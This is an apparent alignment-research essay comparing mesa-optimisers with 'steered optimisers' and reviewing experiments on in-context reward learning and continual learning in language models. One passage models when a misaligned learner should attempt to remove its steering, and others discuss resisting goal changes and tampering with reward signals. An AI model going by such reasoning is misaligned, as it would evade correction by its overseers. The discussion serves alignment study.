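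Since every cell contains an example, we can't infer origin from dependence on reward, or the reverse. Training, not a programmer, produced the frozen bandit network's learning procedure, as with mesa-optimisers, but the network still uses reward, as steered optimisers do. Either label alone leaves out one of these facts. So the last step of the argument fails even if we grant that the network has an internal objective. If we also knew that it used that objective to search, we could call it a mesa-optimiser, but we still couldn't conclude that it isn't steered.

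A more capable network could come close to fitting both descriptions. If training produced a planner that works out what its reward input responds to and adopts those things as goals, the planner would meet the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser. It would differ from a steered optimiser only in that no person wrote it.

### Whether the usual definition is too narrow

Some alignment researchers thought the word "mesa-optimiser" was causing problems before Scholl applied it to DeepMind's networks. *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (Barnett, 2019) argues that humans, the standard example, don't fit the definition. Barnett thinks the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives when it makes a decision, after rules of thumb have eliminated the others. Barnett sees little reason to believe that the brain compares the remaining options against an explicit objective.

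Barnett's other example is a small network playing a game in which keys open chests. The network might follow the wall until it sees a key and then head for the key. This simple rule is enough to explain its behaviour, though an observer could assume that it was ranking its options by how many keys they would bring. Under the same rule, it would also go after useless keys, which Langosco and colleagues' agent collected. Pursuing useless keys in this way is a failure of inner alignment without a mesa-optimiser. Barnett preferred the term "malign generalisation", which refers to a system behaving so badly in new conditions that its developers would rather it had failed completely.

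Shah also found the definition too narrow, and distinguished three things people might worry about:

1. A trained system generalises badly in some arbitrary way.
2. It generalises badly in a way that makes it sensible to describe the system as pursuing a goal, and that goal differs from the base objective.
3. It contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function, which scores outcomes.

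Shah worried mostly about the second and thought the 2019 paper had led most readers to worry about the third. This affects what researchers try. For example, they might hope to make a network safe by finding and reading its objective, but Barnett pointed out that this will be much harder if the network has no clean, explicit objective.

One of the paper's co-authors was happy to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, but wanted to keep the claim that a trained system's own goals generally differ from the reward used to select it. If the second claim is what matters, the distinction between mesa-optimisers and steered optimisers matters much less, because a steered optimiser's goals can also differ from its reward.

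Another commenter defended the focus on search with a story about three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol reads and talks to people, and would leave only if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on his escape. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all five fail for Carol is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. Bob can plan for a moment when they all fail together, so he is nearly as dangerous as Alice. Barnett may be right that people mostly follow rules of thumb, but the danger they pose could still come from the occasional hour of planning.

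If a definition is so wide that search is everywhere, finding search tells us nothing new. Shah made this point in reply to Scholl, whose "search panpsychist" joke came from a worry that many interesting systems look like piles of thermostats from the wrong angle. Shah had a practical reason for caring about this. When Shah objected to Scholl's 2020 post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, the post had more votes from the alignment forum's members than any earlier post. Hubinger had voted for it too, despite agreeing that it contained no new evidence of mesa-optimisation.

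### Evolution as a model of AI development

Much of the appeal of the search-over-algorithms scenario comes from evolution, which did produce a learner with its own goals. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) argues that people are unlikely to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) the same way. In the analogy Byrnes rejects, an automated outer process searches for an inner algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm then thinks and learns without further help from the outer process. He expected AI development to have at most two of these three features.

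Some of Byrnes's reasons are historical. Engineers who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics rather than running an automated search over thousands of generations of wings. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves. He thinks the general reason is that automated search works best for algorithms that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple ideas, so he thinks they suit human designers.

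He also argues that the search would take too long. If an inner learner needs a month to build an understanding of the world from scratch, ten years of running it, scoring it and starting again yields only 120 scores. That might be enough to adjust a few settings, but hardly enough to invent a new way of learning. Running many copies at once would produce more scores but cost much more.

Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to a program's source code, with engineers in the role of evolution. Learning during a lifetime then corresponds to training, and an adult to the trained system. On this comparison, the inner alignment problem to prepare for is the one between the brainstem and the neocortex. Byrnes thinks this problem differs from the one between evolution and the brain, but doesn't think it is any easier.

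One commenter called the post a straw man and cited work by Co-Reyes and colleagues. Their automated search had arrived at temporal-difference learning, the rule that links dopamine to errors in predicting reward. Byrnes answered that the researchers had deliberately built their search space to include that rule. He estimated that the search supplied at most 104 bits of information, alongside what he guessed would be thousands of lines of human-written code.

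The DeepMind networks are a better counterexample. Byrnes believed that meta-learning research only tuned the settings of learning algorithms that people had designed, although he said he was no expert and allowed for exceptions. In the basic bandit network, the outer learner set every weight. Standard LSTM units have four sets of connections among themselves, so 48 of them have $4 \times 48 \times 48 = 9{,}216$ such weights. Some of these may not matter, but no person designed the procedure they carry out. This exception is small, since bandits are far easier than the problems Byrnes had in mind.

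He also doubted that a plain LSTM could learn anything like tree search without running it extremely inefficiently. The Sokoban network did learn to compare paths without being programmed to, but its special design gave it help that a plain LSTM would lack. Another commenter expected that a well-chosen network could run almost any useful algorithm with much less than a tenfold loss in efficiency.

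Shah replied to Byrnes that evolution is a poor guide to how people will make AGI, if the idea is that they will literally use natural selection, but a good guide to how inner alignment problems can arise. Byrnes agreed that his post was about the first use of the analogy. This division seems right. The case against the first use makes AGI less likely to come from the search described in the left-hand column of Byrnes's table, but a network that such a search has already produced can still have the wrong objective.

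A reader of Byrnes's draft raised a different objection. Reinforcement learning shapes a network's overall structure much as evolution shaped the brain's, and the reader saw no reason why an inner learner shouldn't eventually change the weights as well. If that happens, weight changes would no longer be a sign that the outer learner is at work, and freezing the weights could switch off part of the inner learner too.

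### How goals come apart from the reward

The two scenarios lead to different mistakes. A base optimiser compares algorithms by their performance in training, so it can't choose between two objectives that produce the same behaviour there. If the system learns the wrong one, the mistake may show up only in new conditions, as it did with the CoinRun agent. After the weights freeze, new rewards can't change the objective directly, so the developers have to retrain the system.

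A steered optimiser forms its goals during one long run from whatever seems to predict its rewards. If a supervisor always smiles when giving a reward, the learner may come to want smiles. The supervisor can correct this by smiling without giving a reward, as long as the learner keeps encountering the signal.

A steered subsystem may have reason to avoid some rewards. Someone who refuses an addictive drug judges the future craving by their present goals, and by those goals they are right to refuse. They need not dislike reward in general, only foresee that this particular reward would give them a goal they don't want. Byrnes regards this kind of avoidance as the typical failure of inner alignment in humans. He also thinks almost every productivity trick is a way of manipulating one's own future rewards.

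A reader of *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* suggested that steered systems could rebel sooner than mesa-optimisers. A mesa-optimiser that no longer changes can wait until it is strong enough to succeed. A steered optimiser may lose its present goal if it waits, so it might make a clumsy attempt while people can still stop it.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that an attempt to remove the steering would succeed with probability 0.2 now, and that this rises by 0.1 each year. Let $s$ be the chance each year that the steering replaces the learner's goal. If failure and a replaced goal are both worth nothing by the learner's present standard, then planning an attempt for year $t$ is worth

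$$(0.2 + 0.1t)(1-s)^t.$$

With $s = 0.3$, the value is 0.20 now, 0.21 after one year and 0.196 after two, so the best time to act is after one year, when the attempt would still fail 70% of the time. With $s = 0$, the value keeps rising until success is certain in year eight.

The hurry comes from the risk of losing the goal. A mesa-optimiser still in training also faces that risk, as does a frozen one if its developers plan to retrain it. Byrnes also thought a steered learner might take a long time to understand its situation, and by then be capable enough to plan around the signals skilfully. He was unsure which kind of system was more likely to make a clumsy attempt.

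The same reader accepted Byrnes's correction that only a misaligned steered optimiser has this incentive. People often treat their future reactions as evidence about what they value. The reader might think that endlessly eating a wonderful cake sounds good, but allow that it could turn out to feel empty. Byrnes asked what would happen if the cake contained a tiny robot that replaced the feeling of emptiness with one of fulfilment. The reader wouldn't eat that cake, which shows that someone can accept correction from a signal without accepting every change made to the signal.

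### What a learner should defer to

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser "corrigibly aligned" if its objective points to the base objective instead of containing a separate copy of it. Such a learner wants whatever the outer layer is rewarding. Byrnes thinks the nearest human equivalent is hedonism, and he doesn't want AI systems to have it. A learner that values the reward signal for its own sake has a reason to tamper with the signal, so this approach would solve inner alignment but make outer alignment much worse. Byrnes would rather steer the learner towards what its programmers intend.

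Thomas Kwa, another commenter, asked which outer optimiser such a learner should point to. Evolution produced humans, humans run gradient descent, and gradient descent produces a model, so a model that defers to an optimiser outside itself could serve the goals of any of the three. Byrnes's comparison with hedonism assumes that the model would choose whatever is immediately upstream of its reward, but Kwa didn't find that obvious. Byrnes replied that discussing steered optimisers directly was probably more useful than looking for the best analogy with the 2019 paper.

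Kwa's question also applies to the frozen bandit network. An experimenter's program gives the network a reward reading from a lever, and training gave the network its response to that reading. If the network had an objective, it could be a high reading, a high payout from the lever, or something that merely went along with both in training. Taking control of the readings would serve the first objective. Keeping them accurate would serve the second, because the network would need them to find the better lever. Cutting off the signal would serve neither, unless the signal could also change the objective.

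## Language models that learn in context or after release

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. While people use the model, its rewards, earlier attempts and notes can all be text. An experimenter can therefore remove, falsify or reverse a reward by editing a line of text, without changing the model's weights, and see whether the learning changes accordingly.

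### Learning from text with fixed weights

Most language models are transformers. They pass each token through a stack of layers and cache some of the activations, which the layers can use when processing later tokens. The model then outputs a token, adds it to the context and repeats. Experience can therefore affect later output through cached activations and through text the model has written. If a user points out a bug, the correction stays in the context and can improve the next answer.

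This learning normally disappears when the conversation ends. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and says most current AI systems don't have it by default. Developers make up for this by giving the systems notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes programs that summarise old conversations and insert the summaries into new ones, and coding agents that load instruction files at the start of every session. When a long task fills the context, the system condenses hours of work into a few thousand tokens and continues from there. The essay compares these systems to a person with amnesia who relies on diaries.

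*Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that such methods will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. As an example of how they go wrong, it describes Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that tends to treat any note at the start of its context as important. Kimi keeps bringing up a note about apples that Claude, Anthropic's model, ignores.

### Imitating a learning algorithm

Language models get much of their ability from imitating text. One line of research asks whether a network can acquire a learning algorithm in the same way, by imitating a system that is learning. It began at DeepMind with Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. Their method has three steps:

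1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks, and save every observation, action and reward from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones.
2. Train a transformer to predict each action from the history before it.
3. Freeze the transformer's weights and let it act in a new task, with its own attempts filling the context.

The second step minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right),$$

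where $n$ is the task, $h_{t-1}$ the history so far, $o_t$ the current observation and $a_t$ the action that the original algorithm took. Reward appears in the history but never adjusts the transformer's weights. The transformer may still learn to improve because the algorithm it imitates was improving. After a run of mediocre attempts, the most likely next action is a slightly better one.

In one test, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9 × 9 room. Training included fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions. The frozen transformer improved over successive episodes until it was nearly optimal, and it needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated. A transformer that had imitated only expert behaviour generally failed to learn. In a simpler version of the room, the transformer needed a context of two to four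 episodes to learn a near-optimal procedure.

Laskin and colleagues also tested a transformer on bandits. The better levers were usually odd-numbered in training and even-numbered in the test. The transformer learned the new bandits nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm it had imitated, so it can't have relied only on a memory of which levers were good in training.

The new tasks were still close to the old ones. Picking one key-and-door combination out of 6,561 takes about 12.7 bits, so these experiments may be cases of what Demski called task location. Byrnes thinks this line of research seldom separates learning what a teacher does from learning how the teacher learns. Someone who watches a friend take twenty attempts to beat the final opponent in a video game, and then wins in two, has learned the winning strategy but may have learned nothing about how to learn. For a later paper of the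 same kind, Byrnes suggested ending the training histories well before the teacher finishes improving. A student that had learned to learn should then keep improving beyond the best performance it saw.

### Removing, falsifying and reversing the reward

Other researchers start with ordinary language models and put rewards in the prompt. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sets of four numbers to combine into 24. Before each new attempt, the prompt listed the model's earlier attempts with a score from 0 to 3 beside each step. GPT-4.1 itself produced the scores, under a different prompt. After 50 attempts, the model had solved 90% of the problems at least once. With 50 independent attempts, it solved 49%, even though a checker picked out any correct answer.

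Performance fell when Song and colleagues removed the rewards. In another model, Qwen3-32B, they examined attention heads, the parts that select which earlier text to use, and found that 29% attended significantly more or less to high-scoring responses. This is weaker evidence that the model uses the scores, because high-scoring responses also differ from the others in content.

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) tested models on classification tasks in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*. In one task, a model had to assign bank customers' questions to 77 categories, and after each guess it was told only whether the guess was right. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2% with its weights frozen. Removing or reversing the rewards almost eliminated the improvement, but reversing only 10% of them did little harm.

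By contrast, the finding by Kwon and colleagues that false or missing rewards hardly matter came from programming problems and simulated science tasks. In a separate test on programming, they kept the attempts in the prompt the same and changed only the rewards. In 213 of 360 pairings of a problem with a model, the model did no better than it did without earlier attempts. In 133, it improved but did at least as well with random or reversed rewards as with true ones. True rewards gave the best result in only 14.

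That last number is weaker evidence than it seems. If rewards had no effect and no scores tied, true rewards would still score highest in about a third of the 147 pairings that improved. They did so in under a tenth, so many scores probably tied, and this kind of count can't detect small effects.

Kwon and colleagues also measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced an earlier attempt:

| What the prompt contained | Worst attempt reproduced | Best attempt reproduced |
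|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten earlier attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| The same attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's reward reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |

The rewards moved every rate in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts. But the largest effect of a reward on the probability the model gave to an attempt was about 14% of the effect of showing the worst attempt at all. An attempt's position in the list could matter much more than its reward. Moving the best attempt to the end raised its rate from 3.0% to 13.2%.

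The different uses of reward in these experiments may help explain their different results. In Monea and colleagues' most successful methods, a program used the reward to select the examples the model would see, keeping correct guesses and discarding the rest. When the simplest method kept every guess and labelled it right or wrong, the model did not learn effectively. Kwon and colleagues left failed attempts in the prompt regardless of their rewards. Both sets of results suggest that these models tend to imitate the examples in their prompt and make limited use of labels that mark an example as bad.

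The tasks also differ. With 77 equally likely categories, being told that a guess is right supplies $\log_2 77 \approx 6.3$ bits, while being told it is wrong supplies only $\log_2(77/76) \approx 0.02$ bits. These verdicts are also the model's main source of information about how this bank sorts its questions. But a programming problem specifies what the program should do, and a model can get ideas from an old attempt even if its score is false. Kwon and colleagues could shuffle the lines of old programs or insert errors without making them less useful.

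Kwon and colleagues did not test models with more than 100 billion weights or models trained specifically for this kind of learning, so larger models may use rewards better. For the models they tested, choosing which attempts to show in the prompt would be a better way to steer the model than editing the scores.

### Can a model learn by imitation to keep learning?

In March 2026, Byrnes argued that imitation can't teach a model to keep learning in the way people do. His example is a deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games by changing its weights over a very large number of steps. Suppose a transformer learns to predict a Q-network's moves as the Q-network improves from random to expert play, and the transformer's weights are then frozen. To keep improving as the Q-network would, the transformer has to reproduce in its activations what the Q-network does through millions of weight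 changes.

Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could consider every possible algorithm, including the Q-network and its update rule. A real transformer can represent only what fits into its forward pass, the single trip through the layers that produces a token. He also grants that activations can imitate a few weight updates, citing earlier work by von Oswald's group. But he thinks the only practical way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out, so a system that does this is running the learning algorithm rather than imitating it. He later extended the claim from imitation to every kind of training, including reinforcement learning.

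The claim is about scale, so the recurrent networks that learned bandits over a hundred pulls don't refute it. One of the people who replied trained a recurrent network to imitate UCB for 50 pulls and reported that it kept learning until the hundredth. That small experiment doesn't refute the claim either. A bandit player needs only a few running counts, which are easy to carry forward.

#### A model that has never seen linear algebra

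Byrnes's thought experiment is about concepts that build on one another. Developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a language model's training data. After training, they put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model will fail, but nobody has run the experiment.

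Byrnes argues that the concepts have to be learned in order. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without understanding matrices. A student works through the same books for weeks, and each concept she masters changes her brain so that she can understand the next page. The model's weights don't change as it reads. He thinks written notes wouldn't help, because they only make the textbook longer. Even if the student could send her notes back to her earlier self, that self would still need weeks to understand them.

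One reply was that the cache works somewhat like updated weights. Once a model has worked out what a matrix is, later tokens can use the stored activations without working it out again. The replier accepted Byrnes's point that information in the cache only moves upwards, so layer 4 can't use anything that layer 7 worked out at an earlier token. A chain of reasoning that stays in the cache therefore can't have more steps than the model has layers, however long the context.

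Writing removes this limit. When the model outputs a token, the result of its top layer goes back in at the bottom, and the next pass can build on it. The model could write a short explanation of matrices, and its early layers could then turn that explanation into activations that later passes use. But a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 17 bits, so writing down a million 16-bit weights would take nearly a million tokens. A model that copied the Q-network's weights into its notes after every update would soon run out of context.

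Notes don't have to copy weights to work, though, just as a textbook doesn't have to copy its author's brain. They work if the text lets this particular model use a concept within one pass. Byrnes thinks no such text exists for eigenvectors. The replier thought a near-future model might be able to write one, because reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that suit its own early layers, try several, and notice when one has failed. They admitted that this could be messy and extremely inefficient, but added that automating AI research might not require learning anything as deep as linear algebra from scratch.

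#### Training a model to use its own notes

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, tested on a small scale whether reinforcement learning can select for this. Their method, LaMer, is the meta-reinforcement learning of 2016 with text as part of the memory. A language model gets up to three attempts at a task. After a failure, it writes a reflection, and both the attempt and the reflection stay in the context for the next try. Training gives early actions credit for later success. With the discount the researchers used, a failed first attempt earns 0.6 of the reward if the second succeeds, so the model can gain from an attempt that only gathers information.

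They compared it with the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method they tried. All the results are for Qwen3-4B with its weights frozen.

| Task | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three | Ordinary training, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 42.4% | 55.9% | 41.6% | 44.1% |
| Minesweeper | 44.1% | 74.4% | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| Simulated online shopping | 67.8% | 89.1% | 73.4% | 75.2% |

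Some of the gain may come from trying something different, since ordinary training left the model repeating itself. But the notes clearly mattered, because in Sokoban a model that kept only its reflections succeeded 56.4% of the time within three attempts, compared with 34.8% for one that kept only the record of its moves. Training can therefore make a model better at writing and using notes for itself. These notes only had to last for two more attempts at a puzzle, which is a much smaller task than founding a field of mathematics.

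#### The proofs of autumn 2026

To support his argument, Byrnes said mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, for all their achievements, had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. A few months later, AI systems settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026).

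These results rule out using mathematics as evidence that language models can do only routine work. They also make it harder to believe that a model soon reaches the limit of what it can do with the concepts already in its weights, since those concepts, together with whatever the systems worked out along the way, were enough to solve problems that people had failed to solve for generations.

These results don't settle the question about frozen weights. We can't tell from a finished proof how much of it depended on learning during the work and how much on what the model had already learned in training. A new combination of known ideas can also resolve an old conjecture, and Byrnes had always allowed that models can recombine what they know. It's also uncertain who had the central idea in the Navier–Stokes case. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after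 hearing about his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

The proofs would bear on Byrnes's argument more directly if one of them introduced a body of new concepts. Researchers could then give those concepts, as text, to a frozen model whose training data didn't contain them, and test whether the model could extend them. That would be close to the linear algebra experiment, but would take much less work than filtering a whole training set.

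### Weights that change after release

Byrnes expects that someone will eventually build a system that really keeps learning, and that programmers will write its weight updates explicitly. Some researchers already have. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Hope, a 2025 design from the researchers behind an earlier one called Titans. Both store new information in weights while they run. In outline, Hope works like this:

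1. As text arrives, the network turns each piece into a key and a value, two lists of numbers. The key works like a label and the value like the thing to remember.
2. A small memory network tries to predict the value from the key. A large error means that the text was surprising.
3. The memory network changes its own weights to reduce the error, and lets older associations fade.
4. To recall something, the system feeds in a new key and reads off the memory network's answer.
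5. Further modules, which also change as they run, decide how to form the keys and values and how fast to learn and forget.
6. Other parts of the network update at different rates, some after short stretches of text and others after long ones.

For Titans, steps 2 and 3 come down to

$$\ell(W) = \lVert M_W(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2, \qquad S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \lambda_t \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}), \qquad W_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,W_{t-1} + S_t.$$

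$M_W$ is the memory network with weights $W$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the key and value, $\lambda_t$ is the learning rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate of forgetting, and $S_t$ carries some of the last update into the next. For example, a memory with a single weight that starts at 0 might be given a key of 1 and a value of 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, no forgetting and nothing carried over between updates, the first update moves the weight to 0.4. A second update on the same pair moves it to 0.72, so the memory's output gets closer to 2 each time.

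In one experiment, researchers gave a language model two rare languages to learn, Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, the model forgot the first language after learning the second. A version whose parts updated at three different rates kept nearly all of the first. The largest model the researchers trained from scratch with this design is small, at 1.3 billion weights, and nearly all of its weights can change during use. A company would have to store and run separate weights for each user, which is expensive.

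Hope's update signal is its error in predicting values from keys. The designers chose this signal, and the original training determined how the system initially forms keys and values. Users supply the text and so affect what the system stores, but nobody sends it a reward while it runs. Like the prediction error that guided SCOUT's robots, this error doesn't rank outcomes.

Hope's weights change throughout its use, but it isn't steered in Byrnes's sense, because nothing in its update rule turns a stored association into a goal. The associations it stores could still change its behaviour, and even the goals it appears to have, but as a side effect.

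*Learning, Fast and Slow*, by Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, describes a method that comes closer. It changes a language model's weights slowly through reinforcement learning and quickly rewrites the model's context in response to written feedback. On reasoning tasks, it needed as little as a third of the data that reinforcement learning alone required. It also changed the model's behaviour up to 70% less, by a standard measure. When the tasks kept changing, it went on learning after reinforcement learning alone had stalled. If a developer ran this method after release, people would have written the rule for changing the weights and would still control the reward. That is much of what Byrnes means by steering, but the model would also have to form goals from the reward and plan how to achieve them.

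### Which description fits

| System | What changes in use | What guides the change | How well the labels fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model with its past attempts in the prompt | Context and activations | Mostly which attempts it sees; the reward text has a smaller effect | A policy responding to observations; the experiments don't test for search |
| Jiang and colleagues' model | Context and activations | Failed attempts and its own reflections on them | Training produced the inner learner; nobody has shown that it ranks plans by an objective of its own |
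| Hope | Weights and activations | A prediction error that designers chose | Neither steered nor, on this evidence, a mesa-optimiser |
| Tiwari and colleagues' method, if it ran after release | Weights and context | Outside reward and written feedback | Steered, if the model forms goals from the reward and plans for them |

The first row covers most language models in everyday use, but it needs qualifying because a model can write out several plans, compare them with a goal in its prompt and choose the best. The model and its text then carry out a search together, and people can read and edit part of the objective. The weights still determine whether the model pursues the goal in the prompt or something else, and the written comparison may not determine its choice. To test both, an experimenter would have to edit the goal and then the comparison, and check whether the choice follows each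 edit.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

A single score is a poor measure of a system that learns. A model that starts at 80% and ends at 82% will have a higher average than one that rises from 40% to 70%, although the second has learned far more. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures initial ability and improvement separately, then tests whether the improvement survives when the environment changes. That last test is necessary because a system can do well at first and then decline, as Orsula and colleagues' robots did.

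Chan warned in a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that widespread use of agents that keep learning would pose major challenges for evaluation and alignment, because many techniques assume one unchanging model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises the same concern about technical alignment research that assumes frozen weights. If researchers find a goal represented in a network's activations, for instance, later updates may move that representation or change its meaning.

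A model with frozen weights can still behave in ways nobody tested when its context is long, but its developers can clear the context and get back the system they evaluated. With a model like Hope, they would have to restore an old copy of the weights and lose what the model has learned since. If each user has a separate copy, the developers also have to decide how many copies to test and how often.
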